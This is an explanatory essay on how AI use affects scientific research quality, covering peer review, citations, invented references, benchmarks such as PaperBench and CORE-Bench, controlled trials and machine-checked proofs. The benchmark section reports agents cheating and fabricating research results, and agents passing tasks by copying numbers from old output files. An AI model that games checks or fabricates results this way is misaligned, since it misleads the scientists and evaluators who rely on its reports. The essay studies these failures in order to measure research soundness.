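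Peer review is also becoming less independent of AI. Referees at *Organization Science* increasingly submit AI-generated reviews, which concentrate more on theory and less on data than human ones do. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched human-written ones. People with graduate training in computer science then judged the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the AI paper in 10. This is a reason to distrust rising review scores if AI wrote some of the reviews, though the pairs were too few and too extreme to show that people generally prefer human-written papers.

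### Citations and readers

Citations show whether other scientists used a paper, at least enough to mention it. Views and downloads accumulate sooner but show only that the title or abstract attracted someone.

Bao and colleagues compared preprints by the same last author, who in many fields is the senior scientist, before and after ChatGPT's release. On bioRxiv and medRxiv, a medical archive, preprints with signs of ChatGPT use ranked about two percentiles higher for views and downloads in their first six months. Citations did not change significantly there or on arXiv. The 95% confidence interval for the change was −1.8 to +0.2 percentiles on the two biomedical archives and −0.3 to +2.5 on arXiv.

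Comparing authors with themselves removes lasting differences in skill and reputation, but the same senior scientist may work with different students on different papers. If the students who used ChatGPT also worked on more fashionable topics, their preprints would have attracted more readers even without it. The data end in March 2024, so even the oldest ChatGPT-assisted preprints had little more than a year to collect citations.

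Comparisons of recent citation totals are especially misleading because AI-assisted papers are newer on average. Suppose journals publish 100 papers a year and every paper receives two citations a year, with or without AI. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for biomedical abstracts give a realistic rise in the number that are AI-assisted:

| Year of publication | AI-assisted papers | Other papers | Citations per paper by the end of 2025 |
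|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 91 | 5 |
| 2024 | 31 | 69 | 3 |
| 2025 | 53 | 47 | 1 |

The AI-assisted papers average 2.1 citations and the others 3.4. The two groups differ only in the papers' age, so this gap of about 40% is not an effect of AI.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports this pattern in real data. AI-assisted papers had fewer total citations, but no consistent advantage or disadvantage when researchers compared citations over equal periods after publication. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found a small drop. Papers with AI marker words had a citation score of 1.04, where 1 is the average for their field and year, while comparable papers from 2016 to 2022 scored between 1.10 and 1.24. Adjusting by calendar year doesn't fully remove the effect of a paper's age, because if AI use rose during the year,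 the marked papers would cluster in its later months and have less time to be cited.

*Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026), by contrast, found that papers with high AI scores received more citations in the first year after publication. In PLoS journals they averaged 2.72 citations, against 2.28 for papers with low scores, and in Nature Portfolio journals they averaged 12.74, against 12.09. The association remained after adjusting for the journal, discipline, date and authors' characteristics. AI users may still have chosen busier topics, where any paper is cited sooner.

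These results make a large fall in early citations unlikely. Early citations are a weak guide to soundness, though, because scientists often cite a new paper long before anyone has checked it.

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references, combining plausible authors, journals and titles into a citation for a paper that does not exist. Invented references are clearly faults and anyone can verify them, so using them as evidence on quality avoids most of the arguments about what quality means.

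*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises two large counts. In one, published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Zhao and colleagues, who searched 111 million references in four collections of papers, estimated that about 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025 alone.

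The rise is even clearer in computational linguistics, the field that studies language models. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with non-existent references at the field's three main conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent, EMNLP 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of affected papers at these conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number of references verified as invented at SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

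Researchers can easily overcount fabricated references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a 17% fabrication rate in surveys of research on language models. When the researchers checked the surveys' source files, they found that the rate was about 0.14% of references. Nearly all of the original figure came from errors in extracting and classifying the references. The counts from *Testing Our Foundations* are less prone to such errors because people checked the suspicious references by hand.

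The evidence that AI has a causal effect is stronger for invented references than for citations or review scores. People often get a page number wrong but seldom invent an entire article, whereas language models do so readily. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes a 2023 test in which 55% of the references GPT-3.5 supplied were fabricated, as were 18% of GPT-4's. Better models fabricate fewer references, but many more people now use language models. Still, a careless author might have made other mistakes without AI, so the count of invented references doesn't measure AI's net effect on errors.

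Papers with fabricated references are also rare. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 77% of biomedical papers in 2025 had AI help in the main text. Even if all the fabricated references were in those papers, only about 1 in 350 of them contained one. If they were all in the 53% of papers with AI help in the abstract, the rate would be about 1 in 240. An invented reference suggests that nobody checked the bibliography, but a paper's analysis may be sound or faulty whether or not its references are real.

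### Retractions, formulaic papers and replication

Retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published paper, can reveal more serious faults. But someone has to notice a problem and the journal has to act, which can take years, so it is too early to judge papers from 2025 by their retraction rates, just as it is by their citation counts. Retraction rates may also rise because readers have begun to scrutinise papers that sound like AI.

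AI-assisted writing could increase errors in the literature without adding an error to any single analysis. Large public datasets, such as national health surveys, contain thousands of pairs of variables that someone could test for a link. Suppose a research group tests 1,000 pairs, of which 50 are truly linked. Its tests detect 80% of real links and report a false one 5% of the time:

Real links found = 50 × 0.80 = 40

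False links found = 950 × 0.05 = 47.5

More than half the "discoveries" are false. If the group had instead tested only pairs that it had good reason to suspect, and half of those were truly linked, about 6% of its discoveries would be false. Language models make it much easier to turn each of those 88 results into a paper using the same template, though they don't change the share that are false. A referee who sees only one of the papers may find nothing wrong with it.

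Repeating the scientists' work would test its quality more directly. A result is reproducible if others can get it again from the same data and code, and it replicates if it also holds in new data. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) argues that AI agents have made testing reproducibility trivial because they persist with messy code longer than human referees do. This could give researchers a measure of soundness for thousands of papers. It would cover only scientists who share their data, who may be unusually careful, and a result can be reproducible even if the analysis doesn't address the right question.

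### Wider reading and narrower topics

None of these measures shows how varied research is. Hao and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) classified more than 40 million papers by whether they used AI as a research method, such as by applying machine learning to data. Scientists who used AI this way published about three times as many papers but clustered around fewer topics (Tech Times, *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds*, 2026).

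*AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, a commentary on the article, notes that these relationships are associations, not causal effects. Machine learning works best in fields with plentiful data, and those fields may attract productive scientists whether or not they use machine learning. Hao and colleagues also found that the papers citing AI-based work ranged more widely than those citing other work. So AI methods may be useful to many fields even if the studies that develop them are concentrated in a few.

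Kusumegi and colleagues found that reading had become more varied. They compared visits to arXiv from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with visits from Google, before and after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Visitors from Bing became 26.3% more likely to open books, relative to those from Google. They also opened less-cited papers and slightly newer ones, by 0.18 years at the median.

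This difference-in-differences study doesn't need to infer AI use from writing. Its weakness is that people can change search engines. If curious, widely read scientists moved to Bing to try the chatbot, the average Bing visitor's reading would have become more varied even if nobody's reading habits changed.

AI-assisted authors' reference lists changed in a similar direction. Their references were 0.38 years newer, and they were 11.9% more likely to cite books, though the result for books was not significant in the social-science archive. These estimates date adoption to the month of an author's first flagged paper, but there is less reason to expect a spurious effect because the outcome is the kind of work cited, not the number of papers.

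More varied reading is compatible with a narrower range of topics, since ten scientists could each cite a different set of obscure books while all studying the same protein. The studies also concern different uses of AI. A biologist can use machine learning for an analysis without asking a chatbot for help with the paper, or ask a chatbot for help with the paper without using machine learning in the analysis.

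In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) analyses 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and reports that after ChatGPT's release, ideas became less varied and null claims, which assert that something has no effect, fell sharply. In a related experiment, none of the language models spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis when asked for ideas. If scientists stop reporting that treatments or theories fail, readers will get too favourable a picture of them, even when each published result is sound. However, the comparison over time can't isolate AI's contribution, because other changes after 2022 could also have affected the results.

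### Why faster research might be less polished

Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, explain how AI could make papers less thorough even if it never made a mistake. Their model comes from optimal foraging theory, which biologists use to work out how long an animal should feed at one bush before moving to the next. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, is a coauthor.

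They assume that AI is free and error-free, and that scientists are short only of time. A project begins with a discovery phase of length *s*, after which the scientist learns its potential value, *v*. The scientist then drops it or develops it. Development includes required work of length *a*, such as making figures and formatting the manuscript, and an optional period *b* of further experiments, deeper analysis or better prose. Optional work brings diminishing returns. If *z(b)* is the share of the project's potential value that the scientist realises after *b*, the scientist chooses which projects to develop, and for how long, to maximise

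λ = average value realised per project ÷ average time spent per project

Here λ is what an hour of research is worth in the long run. The scientist should keep improving a paper until another hour adds less than λ, and then start something new. When AI shortens discovery or required work, the scientist can reach the next project sooner, so λ rises and the scientist stops improving the current paper earlier.

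A simplified case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every project is worth up to 100 points, and *b* months of optional work yield a share *b* ÷ (1 + *b*) of them, so one month yields half and two months yield two-thirds. The best choice of *b* is then the square root of *s* + *a*.

| | Discovery and required work | Optional work | Value per paper | Papers a year | Value a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
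| No AI | 4 months | 2 months | 67 | 2 | 133 |
| AI speeds up discovery and required work | 1 month | 1 month | 50 | 6 | 300 |
| AI makes optional work four times as fast | 4 months | 1 month | 80 | 2.4 | 192 |
| AI does both | 1 month | 2 weeks | 67 | 8 | 533 |

In the second row, which is the result that drew attention, scientists write three times as many papers and each one is less complete. But the third row follows from the same model. When AI speeds up the optional work, scientists develop their papers more thoroughly, as Duede and colleagues prove in general. Their conclusion that AI pushes scientists "to do more, less well" therefore applies only if AI mainly speeds up the other stages. In the last row, the two effects cancel out and value per paper doesn't change.

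AI-assisted writing includes both required work, such as producing a first draft, and optional work, such as rewriting a confusing argument. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This suggests that, in the stages before writing, AI has sped up the search for ideas more than the work of testing them, but a survey can't show whether anyone has polished their papers less as a result.

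The model also predicts which projects scientists will publish. When discovery gets faster, they become choosier, because they lose less time by abandoning a mediocre project to look for a better one. But they become less choosy when the required work gets faster, because a mediocre project takes less time to write up. An increase in weak papers could therefore come from scientists being less choosy about projects, as well as from their polishing papers less.

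Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, is less worried by the prediction. According to 李, Gans replies that scientists remain free to refine their work, and that more output may justify less polishing. Gans's point about output holds in the model, because λ rises whenever AI shortens a stage of research, so scientists realise more value per year even if each paper is less complete. In the table, value per paper falls by a quarter while value per year more than doubles.

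The calculation leaves out the burden on everyone else. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), another theoretical model, assumes that AI makes papers easier to write while readers have no more attention for checking them. In the table, AI's faster discovery and required work add four papers and 167 points of value a year. If each of those papers took up more than about 42 points' worth of referees' and readers' time, science as a whole would be worse off. *AI-Augmented Research* also points out that papers written with the same AI share its errors, so readers can't treat agreement among them as independent confirmation.

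Bergstrom blames incentives more than the technology. According to 李, Bergstrom thinks universities should judge candidates by their five best papers, which would remove the reason to produce so many. Gartenberg and colleagues found some evidence that such incentives matter. They matched 48 business schools that had sharply increased their publications in prestigious journals after a ranking began to count them in 2005 with 48 schools that had not. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted submissions to *Organization Science* rose more at the schools that had responded to the ranking. The grouping uses behaviour from before ChatGPT, so a recent burst of submissions can't affect it. But it is a rough measure of incentives, and schools that respond to rankings may differ in other ways, such as how quickly they adopt new tools.

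## What benchmarks and controlled trials measure

Benchmark designers choose the AI system, give it a task and materials, and grade its work directly. Researchers in field studies have to infer who used AI and judge the research indirectly. Many benchmark designers also have people attempt the task, because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without a human baseline.

### Tests built from scientific work

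*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers without the authors' code. Agents are language models that can run commands and work through many steps unaided. The benchmark uses 20 papers accepted at ICML 2024, a leading conference. According to Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company, the agent gets the paper, some clarifications written with the original authors' help, and a computer with internet access. The agent has to write all the code, plus a script that regenerates the paper's results on a clean machine.

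Success is a matter of degree. *PaperBench* breaks the 20 papers into 8,316 requirements, each of which a submission meets or fails:

Score = weight of the requirements met ÷ weight of all requirements

In 2025 the best agent scored 21.0% on the full test, and machine-learning PhDs did better on a subset of the papers. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported results on a version that grades the code without running it, with 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. The two versions can give very different scores for the same work. If writing the code, running it and matching the paper's results each carried a third of the weight, a submission that met 90%, 50% and 20% of those requirements would score 53% on the full test and 90% on the code-only version. The rise from 21% to 93% therefore overstates the progress by an unknown amount.

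CORE-Bench tests an easier task, reproducing a paper's results from its original code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the original version of the benchmark and tested 20 combinations of models and settings on 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and social science. An agent succeeds by correctly answering questions about the output. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, scored 100%, and several others scored 97.4%, missing one task.

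Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) set a task of intermediate difficulty for social science papers, in which agents get each paper's methods and data but not its code.

GPQA Diamond tests expert scientific reasoning by scoring answers to graduate-level multiple-choice questions. *FrontierScience*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues, reports scores of 70% for human experts and 39% for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.0% for the model of the same name. Scores are lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader set of expert questions. The highest in OpenAI's comparison is 65.0%, for Claude Fable 5.1 with tools such as web search.

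Whole papers are much harder to score because they have no answer key, and no whole-paper test has a score as well established as these. Developers of systems that write complete papers often have an AI judge imitate a referee. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of judging as noisy, with little ground truth to check it against.

Agreement with human referees is also a flawed measure of an AI judge. If referees reach the right verdict on 80% of papers, a perfect AI judge would agree with them only 80% of the time. A judge that agreed 95% of the time would repeat at least three-quarters of their mistakes.

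Falck and colleagues chose a narrower task that people can check more easily. They remove one results figure from a paper and give an agent an hour to reproduce it, on a smaller scale if necessary. One language model writes a scoring guide for the task without seeing the original figure. Another examines the agent's work, rerunning the code if needed, and scores it from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria, including whether the agent ran the experiment and whether it cheated. They report that the AI judge's scores agree with 117 rankings by 20 researchers who had PhDs or were working towards them. This is good evidence for using the judge on single figures, but it doesn't show that an AI judge can assess a whole paper.

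### One task from prompt to score

One CORE-Bench task asks which group in a medical study had the highest median cardiac concentricity, a measure of the heart's shape. The agent receives the study's code, data and a README file, but no instructions for setting up the software. It has to install the software, find and run the right script, and submit a group name, which a scoring program compares with the stored answer.

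Nadgir and colleagues gave the task to GPT-5.4 in three scaffolds, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands:

| Scaffold | What the agent did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Missed the script, which was one folder deeper, and took a group name from a document about different data | Fail |
| Codex CLI | Hit a permissions error, redirected the script to folders it could use, then ran it | Pass |
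| OpenCode | Installed the missing software, ran the script and calculated each group's median | Pass |

Each pass adds 2.6 percentage points to the agent's total. A pass shows that the agent got the published result from the published code, which is useful to anyone who wants to build on the study, but it doesn't show that the result is right. If the original authors had accidentally swapped two groups' labels in their code, an agent would have to reproduce the mistake to pass.

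### What the scores leave out

These benchmarks mainly test soundness, one of the four parts of research quality, and they cover only some of it. PaperBench tests whether code follows a described method, CORE-Bench tests whether a calculation can be repeated, and GPQA Diamond tests whether a model can recall and apply the relevant science. None of them scores the clarity of prose, although Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reports that scientists use ChatGPT most often for writing and communication and least often for analysis and calculation.

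The designers also choose the question, so the results hardly measure novelty or importance. *NatureBench* (2026) points out that benchmarks built from papers have agents read, review, reproduce or rediscover known findings. An agent can get full marks for answering a trivial question perfectly, although a scientist who chose that question would have done poor research.

Most benchmarks score an AI system's answers without a user checking them. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a careful scientist catches and corrects 80% of its errors, so that 98% of the final answers are right. If a better system is right 96% of the time but the scientist stops checking, the benchmark score rises by six points while the share of correct final answers falls by two. Benchmarks also don't measure how scientists spend the time they save.

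Some evaluators test models on real work to narrow this gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of its employees. Such tests come closer to measuring what an employer or co-author would want to know, but they still don't include a scientist's choices about what to work on.

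Benchmarks make up for these omissions by scoring each model separately, with a precision that field studies lack. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 64.6%. The improvement was visible as soon as the scores came out. The matched study's 2025 estimate, by contrast, covers whatever mix of old and new models was used by the social scientists it tracked.

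Evaluators can also repeat the same work and see where it goes wrong. Nadgir and colleagues traced the causes of 56 failures on CORE-Bench. The most common cause was calculating the wrong quantity (18 cases), and in another 17 cases the agent ran out of time. They also ran five agents five more times each and asked how confident the agents were in their answers. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and no agent's confidence was clearly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A scientist who used these ratings to decide which answers to check would waste a lot of effort, and publication records could not reveal this problem.

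### Why a high score can mislead

A model may have seen a test's answers during training, which is called contamination. Tests based on famous papers are especially exposed because the results appear in so many places online. Designers can keep some questions private and use them to look for signs of contamination. OpenAI did this with FrontierScience, a science benchmark, publishing only 160 of the more than 700 questions it wrote. Designers can also use problems whose solutions nobody has published, though this prevents contamination only until the solutions come out. A group of mathematicians released a set of ten such problems, called First Proof, in early 2026, and Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have solved six of them.

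Another problem is saturation, when the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. On GPQA Diamond, the leading models in OpenAI's comparison score between 92.6% and 96.0%. R&D World reports that Anthropic considers the test saturated and plans to stop reporting it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that now includes harder subsets of older tests. Nadgir and colleagues object to retiring a test as soon as accuracy levels off, because the agents may still differ in cost and consistency. Two of their agents scored 97.4%, but one cost about 60% less to run.

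Designers can also make scores artificially low. OpenAI removed some FrontierScience questions that its own models already answered correctly. GPT-5.2 scored 25% on the research questions in December 2025, but because the easier tasks were missing, it may have been able to do a much larger share of the research tasks scientists might give it.

A benchmark score can depend as much on the set-up as on the model. GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting scored 51.3% on CORE-Bench with one scaffold and 94.9% with another. Safety filters can have a similar effect. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when another model answered the questions it refused, but about 56% when the evaluator counted refusals as failures. The lower score better indicates what a scientist using Fable 5 alone would have got, because the higher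 one reflects what the two models could do together.

Automatic scoring can pass work an expert would reject, which is the most serious weakness for judging research. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks in the original CORE-Bench that agents could solve by a shortcut, such as copying a number from an old output file without running the analysis. They also found 15 other errors, including wrong stored answers and tasks that nobody could solve. These faults were hard to see until agents became good enough to run into them. Even after the corrections, one agent calculated the right answer but failed because it ran out of time before submitting.

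Partial credit can hide serious errors. On FrontierScience's research questions, an answer counts as correct if an AI judge gives it at least seven points out of ten, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Frontierscience Benchmark Evaluates AI Reasoning with 160 Open-Sourced Gold Questions*. The three missing points might be for a minor detail or for the step on which the conclusion depends, and a referee would treat those two answers very differently.

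Agents may also cheat. In safety documentation for GPT-5.6 quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR, an independent evaluator that tested the model before its release, found so much of this behaviour that it could not produce a score. A program that checks only the final answer can give marks for a fabricated result that looks right, whereas reporting that result in a paper would be misconduct.

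### Trials that assign AI at random

A controlled trial puts people back into the picture. Researchers assign some people or tasks at random to work with AI and the rest to work without it. The two groups then differ only by chance at the start, so researchers don't need to assume parallel trends:

Effect = average outcome with AI − average outcome without AI

They also know who was supposed to use AI, so they don't have to look for marker words.

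The best-known trials concern software development, which is relevant because many scientists write code. METR (2026) had experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. In the first trial, in early 2025, AI made the work slower. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks.

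| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers in the follow-up | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers in the follow-up | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither follow-up estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR still believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

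An invented example shows how much this could matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to one hour and makes no difference to the other five. If the developer submits all ten, the trial should find that AI reduces the average time by 38%. If the developer holds back four of the tasks that AI speeds up, the estimate falls to 13%. Because the six submitted tasks are still randomly assigned, the lower estimate is valid for them, but not for all ten.

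An outside analysis of METR's data found an effect in the same direction. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks that AI helps with most are the most likely to be missing from the data, so the 6% is probably too low.

Measuring time has also become harder. Some developers run an AI agent on one task while they work on another, so it is unclear how many hours each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably do speed developers up, but that this trial design has become unreliable. Some participants also said their code quality differed depending on whether they could use AI. The time estimates don't measure quality, so even a precise speed-up would not show whether the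 work got better.

Nadgir and colleagues ran a smaller trial on a task closer to science. Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They worked in 50 sessions, 25 with an AI agent and 25 without, and every paper had at least one of each. Sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long. The real difference is probably larger, since five of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with AI did.

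That is a substantial saving, but the participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they were using AI. In 19 of the 25 AI sessions, the agent did essentially all the work, so the trial mostly compares an agent with a person. No one graded whether the reproduced results were correct. Earlier replicators had been unable to reproduce two of the social science papers perfectly, and a fast session that missed the discrepancy would have looked like a success.

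### Trials of AI feedback

The largest trial in academic publishing tested AI feedback for referees. CSPaper's *Your review may have been co-authored by AI* reports that ICLR 2025 received 11,603 submissions and 44,831 reviews, and that the organisers randomly selected about half the reviews for AI feedback. About an hour after a referee submitted a review, the system pointed out vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. A second set of AI checks filtered out poor feedback before the referee saw it. Referees were free to ignore the feedback, and the paper's authors never saw it.

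About 27% of the referees who received feedback revised their reviews, and together they adopted 12,222 suggestions. Evaluators who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. This is a direct judgement of academic writing, and stronger evidence than a readability formula. But the comparison includes only reviews that referees chose to revise, so it doesn't estimate how much feedback would improve the average review.

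The randomised comparison covers all the reviews selected for feedback, including the many that nobody revised. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* reports that authors' replies to the selected reviews were 48 words longer on average, and that referees' answers to the authors were longer too. If the revisions caused the whole difference in authors' replies, each revision lengthened the reply by about 180 words on average (48 ÷ 0.27).

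Longer replies may mean that referees raised more specific points, or just more points. The 48 words could also overstate the effect. Each paper had three or four referees, only some of whom received feedback, and authors have limited time to respond. If writing more to the referees who received feedback led authors to write less to the others, part of the difference would come from those shorter replies.

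In *When AI Whispered to Thousands of Papers*, Yanjiang (2026) describes a randomised experiment with more than 31,000 preprints in which AI feedback sent directly to authors raised revision rates by 12.55%. Early-career scientists and researchers from under-represented regions benefited most. A revision shows that an author responded, but not whether they fixed a statistical error or reworded the abstract.

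These trials provide stronger evidence of AI's effects on time, length and revision than of its effects on quality. None of them had experts grade finished research papers blind. A controlled trial avoids bias from who chooses to use AI, but it still needs a valid measure of quality.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics already has such a measure for soundness. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified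 the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with separate computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Readers can judge this result without a comparison group or a journal's prestige. A computer check establishes whether the reasoning is sound, provided that people have confirmed that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. The problem had been open for more than 160 years and was one of the most famous in mathematics, so the result is clearly new and important. Its clarity is less certain, because the first version ran to 17 million lines. A version posted five days later, which Rubinstein's checks also confirmed, needed 76,000.

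Machine checking alone doesn't make a result new. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says its latest models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This makes an existing proof more certain, whereas the Riemann proof settled an open question. Smaller advances can also be new. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

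Neither kind of average would show a discovery like the Riemann proof. Most benchmarks exclude open problems because they use questions whose answers the designers already know. Journal rank averages one great paper with thousands of ordinary ones. The matched study had about 54,000 AI users, with an average journal score of 3.9. If one of them moved from a journal with that score to one with a score of 40, the group's average would rise by 0.0007 points, about a sixtieth of the gain the study estimated.

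The proof assistant Lean can't check most research. It can verify that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether survey respondents answered honestly or a laboratory labelled its samples correctly.

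## What field estimates add, and a study that could measure quality

A computer can check a proof, but most research still needs people to judge it. The case for studying such research through publication records, and not only through benchmarks, has four premises:

1. The quality of research depends on how scientists use a tool as well as on what the tool can do.
2. Benchmarks leave the scientists out.
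3. Publication records include them.
4. The outcomes in those records, such as journal placement, rise and fall with quality.

If all four are true, field studies show something about research quality that benchmark scores miss.

### Testing the argument

The claim that use matters has good experimental support. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which consultants with a language model produced work about 30% higher in quality on tasks within the model's abilities, but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on a task just beyond those abilities. Scientists have to judge for themselves which kind of task they face.

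People may also respond differently to the same help. In the trial that sent AI feedback to preprint authors, revisions rose by about 20% for preprints from countries where English isn't an official language and hardly at all for the rest (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*). This contrast is only suggestive, because a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

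Benchmarks usually leave people out. This is as much a reason to run controlled trials as field studies, because both include people.

Publication records cover working scientists with real deadlines, but Filimonovic and colleagues had to infer AI use from titles and abstracts. A university that provides its own chatbot could use the chatbot's logs instead.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and better data on AI use would not strengthen it. Suppose a funder gave AI to a random half of 100,000 scientists, logged every use, and found three years later that both halves published in equally prestigious journals. The comparison would be close to perfect, but it would not show how AI affected quality, because extra weak papers can offset improvements and polished prose can hide errors.

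Some public arguments depend on the premise that steady journal rank means steady quality. ProMarket's *GenAI is already boosting scientific output we should embrace it* (2026) adopts this premise and calls on the research community to rethink its editorial, access and disclosure policies. Steady journal rank isn't a good reason to do so, though there may be others, such as fairness to scientists who struggle to write in English.

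Without the fourth premise, field studies still answer some questions that benchmarks can't:

| Question | Benchmarks | Controlled trials | Field studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model do the task? | Yes, within days of release | Only in combination with a person | No |
| Who uses it? | No | No, because researchers assign it | Yes, if the labels are accurate |
| Where does the saved time go? | No | Only in long trials | Partly: extra papers are visible, extra care mostly isn't |
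| Is the work sound? | On tasks with a known answer | Yes, if experts grade it blind | Weak evidence only |
| Does the literature improve? | No | No, unless the trial is very large | They show its size and range of topics, but not its quality |

### From one scientist's gain to total output

Forecasters who want to know how far AI will speed up science can start with a simple sum. If users would have produced a share s of all papers without AI, and AI raises their output by a proportion g, then

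Total output with AI ÷ total output without AI = 1 + s × g

The result depends heavily on g. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated gains of roughly 7% to 25% once they had removed the bias in their adoption dates, while the matched study of social scientists found 72%. These are the rises in total output that each figure implies:

| Users' share of output | g = 7% | g = 25% | g = 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
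| 30% | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| 60% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| 90% | 6% | 23% | 65% |

In the formula, s should be the users' share of papers, but people often use their share of scientists. The 72% comes mostly from people who publish less than one article a year. If half of all scientists were users but they produced only 30% of the papers, total output would rise by 22%, not 36%.

The right share also depends on the tool. The news site The Decoder reported that 39% of economists in an Anthropic survey were using coding agents in early 2026. These agents write and run programs. If their users produced 39% of economics papers and increased their output by 25%, the field's output would rise by about 10%.

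Co-authorship can inflate the sum too, because a paper with three authors adds one to each author's count. Suppose every author's count rises by 72% while the average team grows from 3 authors to 3.5. The number of distinct papers then rises by only 47%, since 1.72 × 3 ÷ 3.5 = 1.47.

A more serious problem is that field studies can't distinguish growth from displacement. Suppose users and non-users would each have published 50 papers, and journals have room for only 100. If users end up with 1.72 times as many papers as non-users, they have 63 and the non-users have 37. A difference-in-differences study would report a gain of 72%, although the literature hasn't grown.

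Journals can usually expand a little, and scientists have to referee the extra manuscripts. The calculation below assumes that users account for half of output and really do write 72% more. The figures for refereeing and journal space are invented.

| | Papers |
|---|---|
| Output without AI | 100 |
| Extra manuscripts from users | +36 |
| Manuscripts that scientists don't write because they are refereeing | −3 |
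| Manuscripts that no journal has room for | −11 |
| Published papers | 122 |

Each extra manuscript goes to two journals, where three referees each spend six hours on it. Refereeing therefore takes 36 hours per manuscript and 1,296 hours for all 36, enough time to write about three papers at 400 hours each. Journals have room for two-thirds of the remaining 33, so published papers rise by 22%, rather than the 36% that the simple sum gives.

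Even if scientists published 22% more papers, science would not necessarily move 22% faster. If AI helps ten teams publish the same finding, they add ten papers but only one discovery. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that Hao and colleagues' study of AI as a research method linked it to less follow-on engagement as well as narrower topics. Both would reduce what other scientists gain from each additional paper.

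### What arXiv's submissions show

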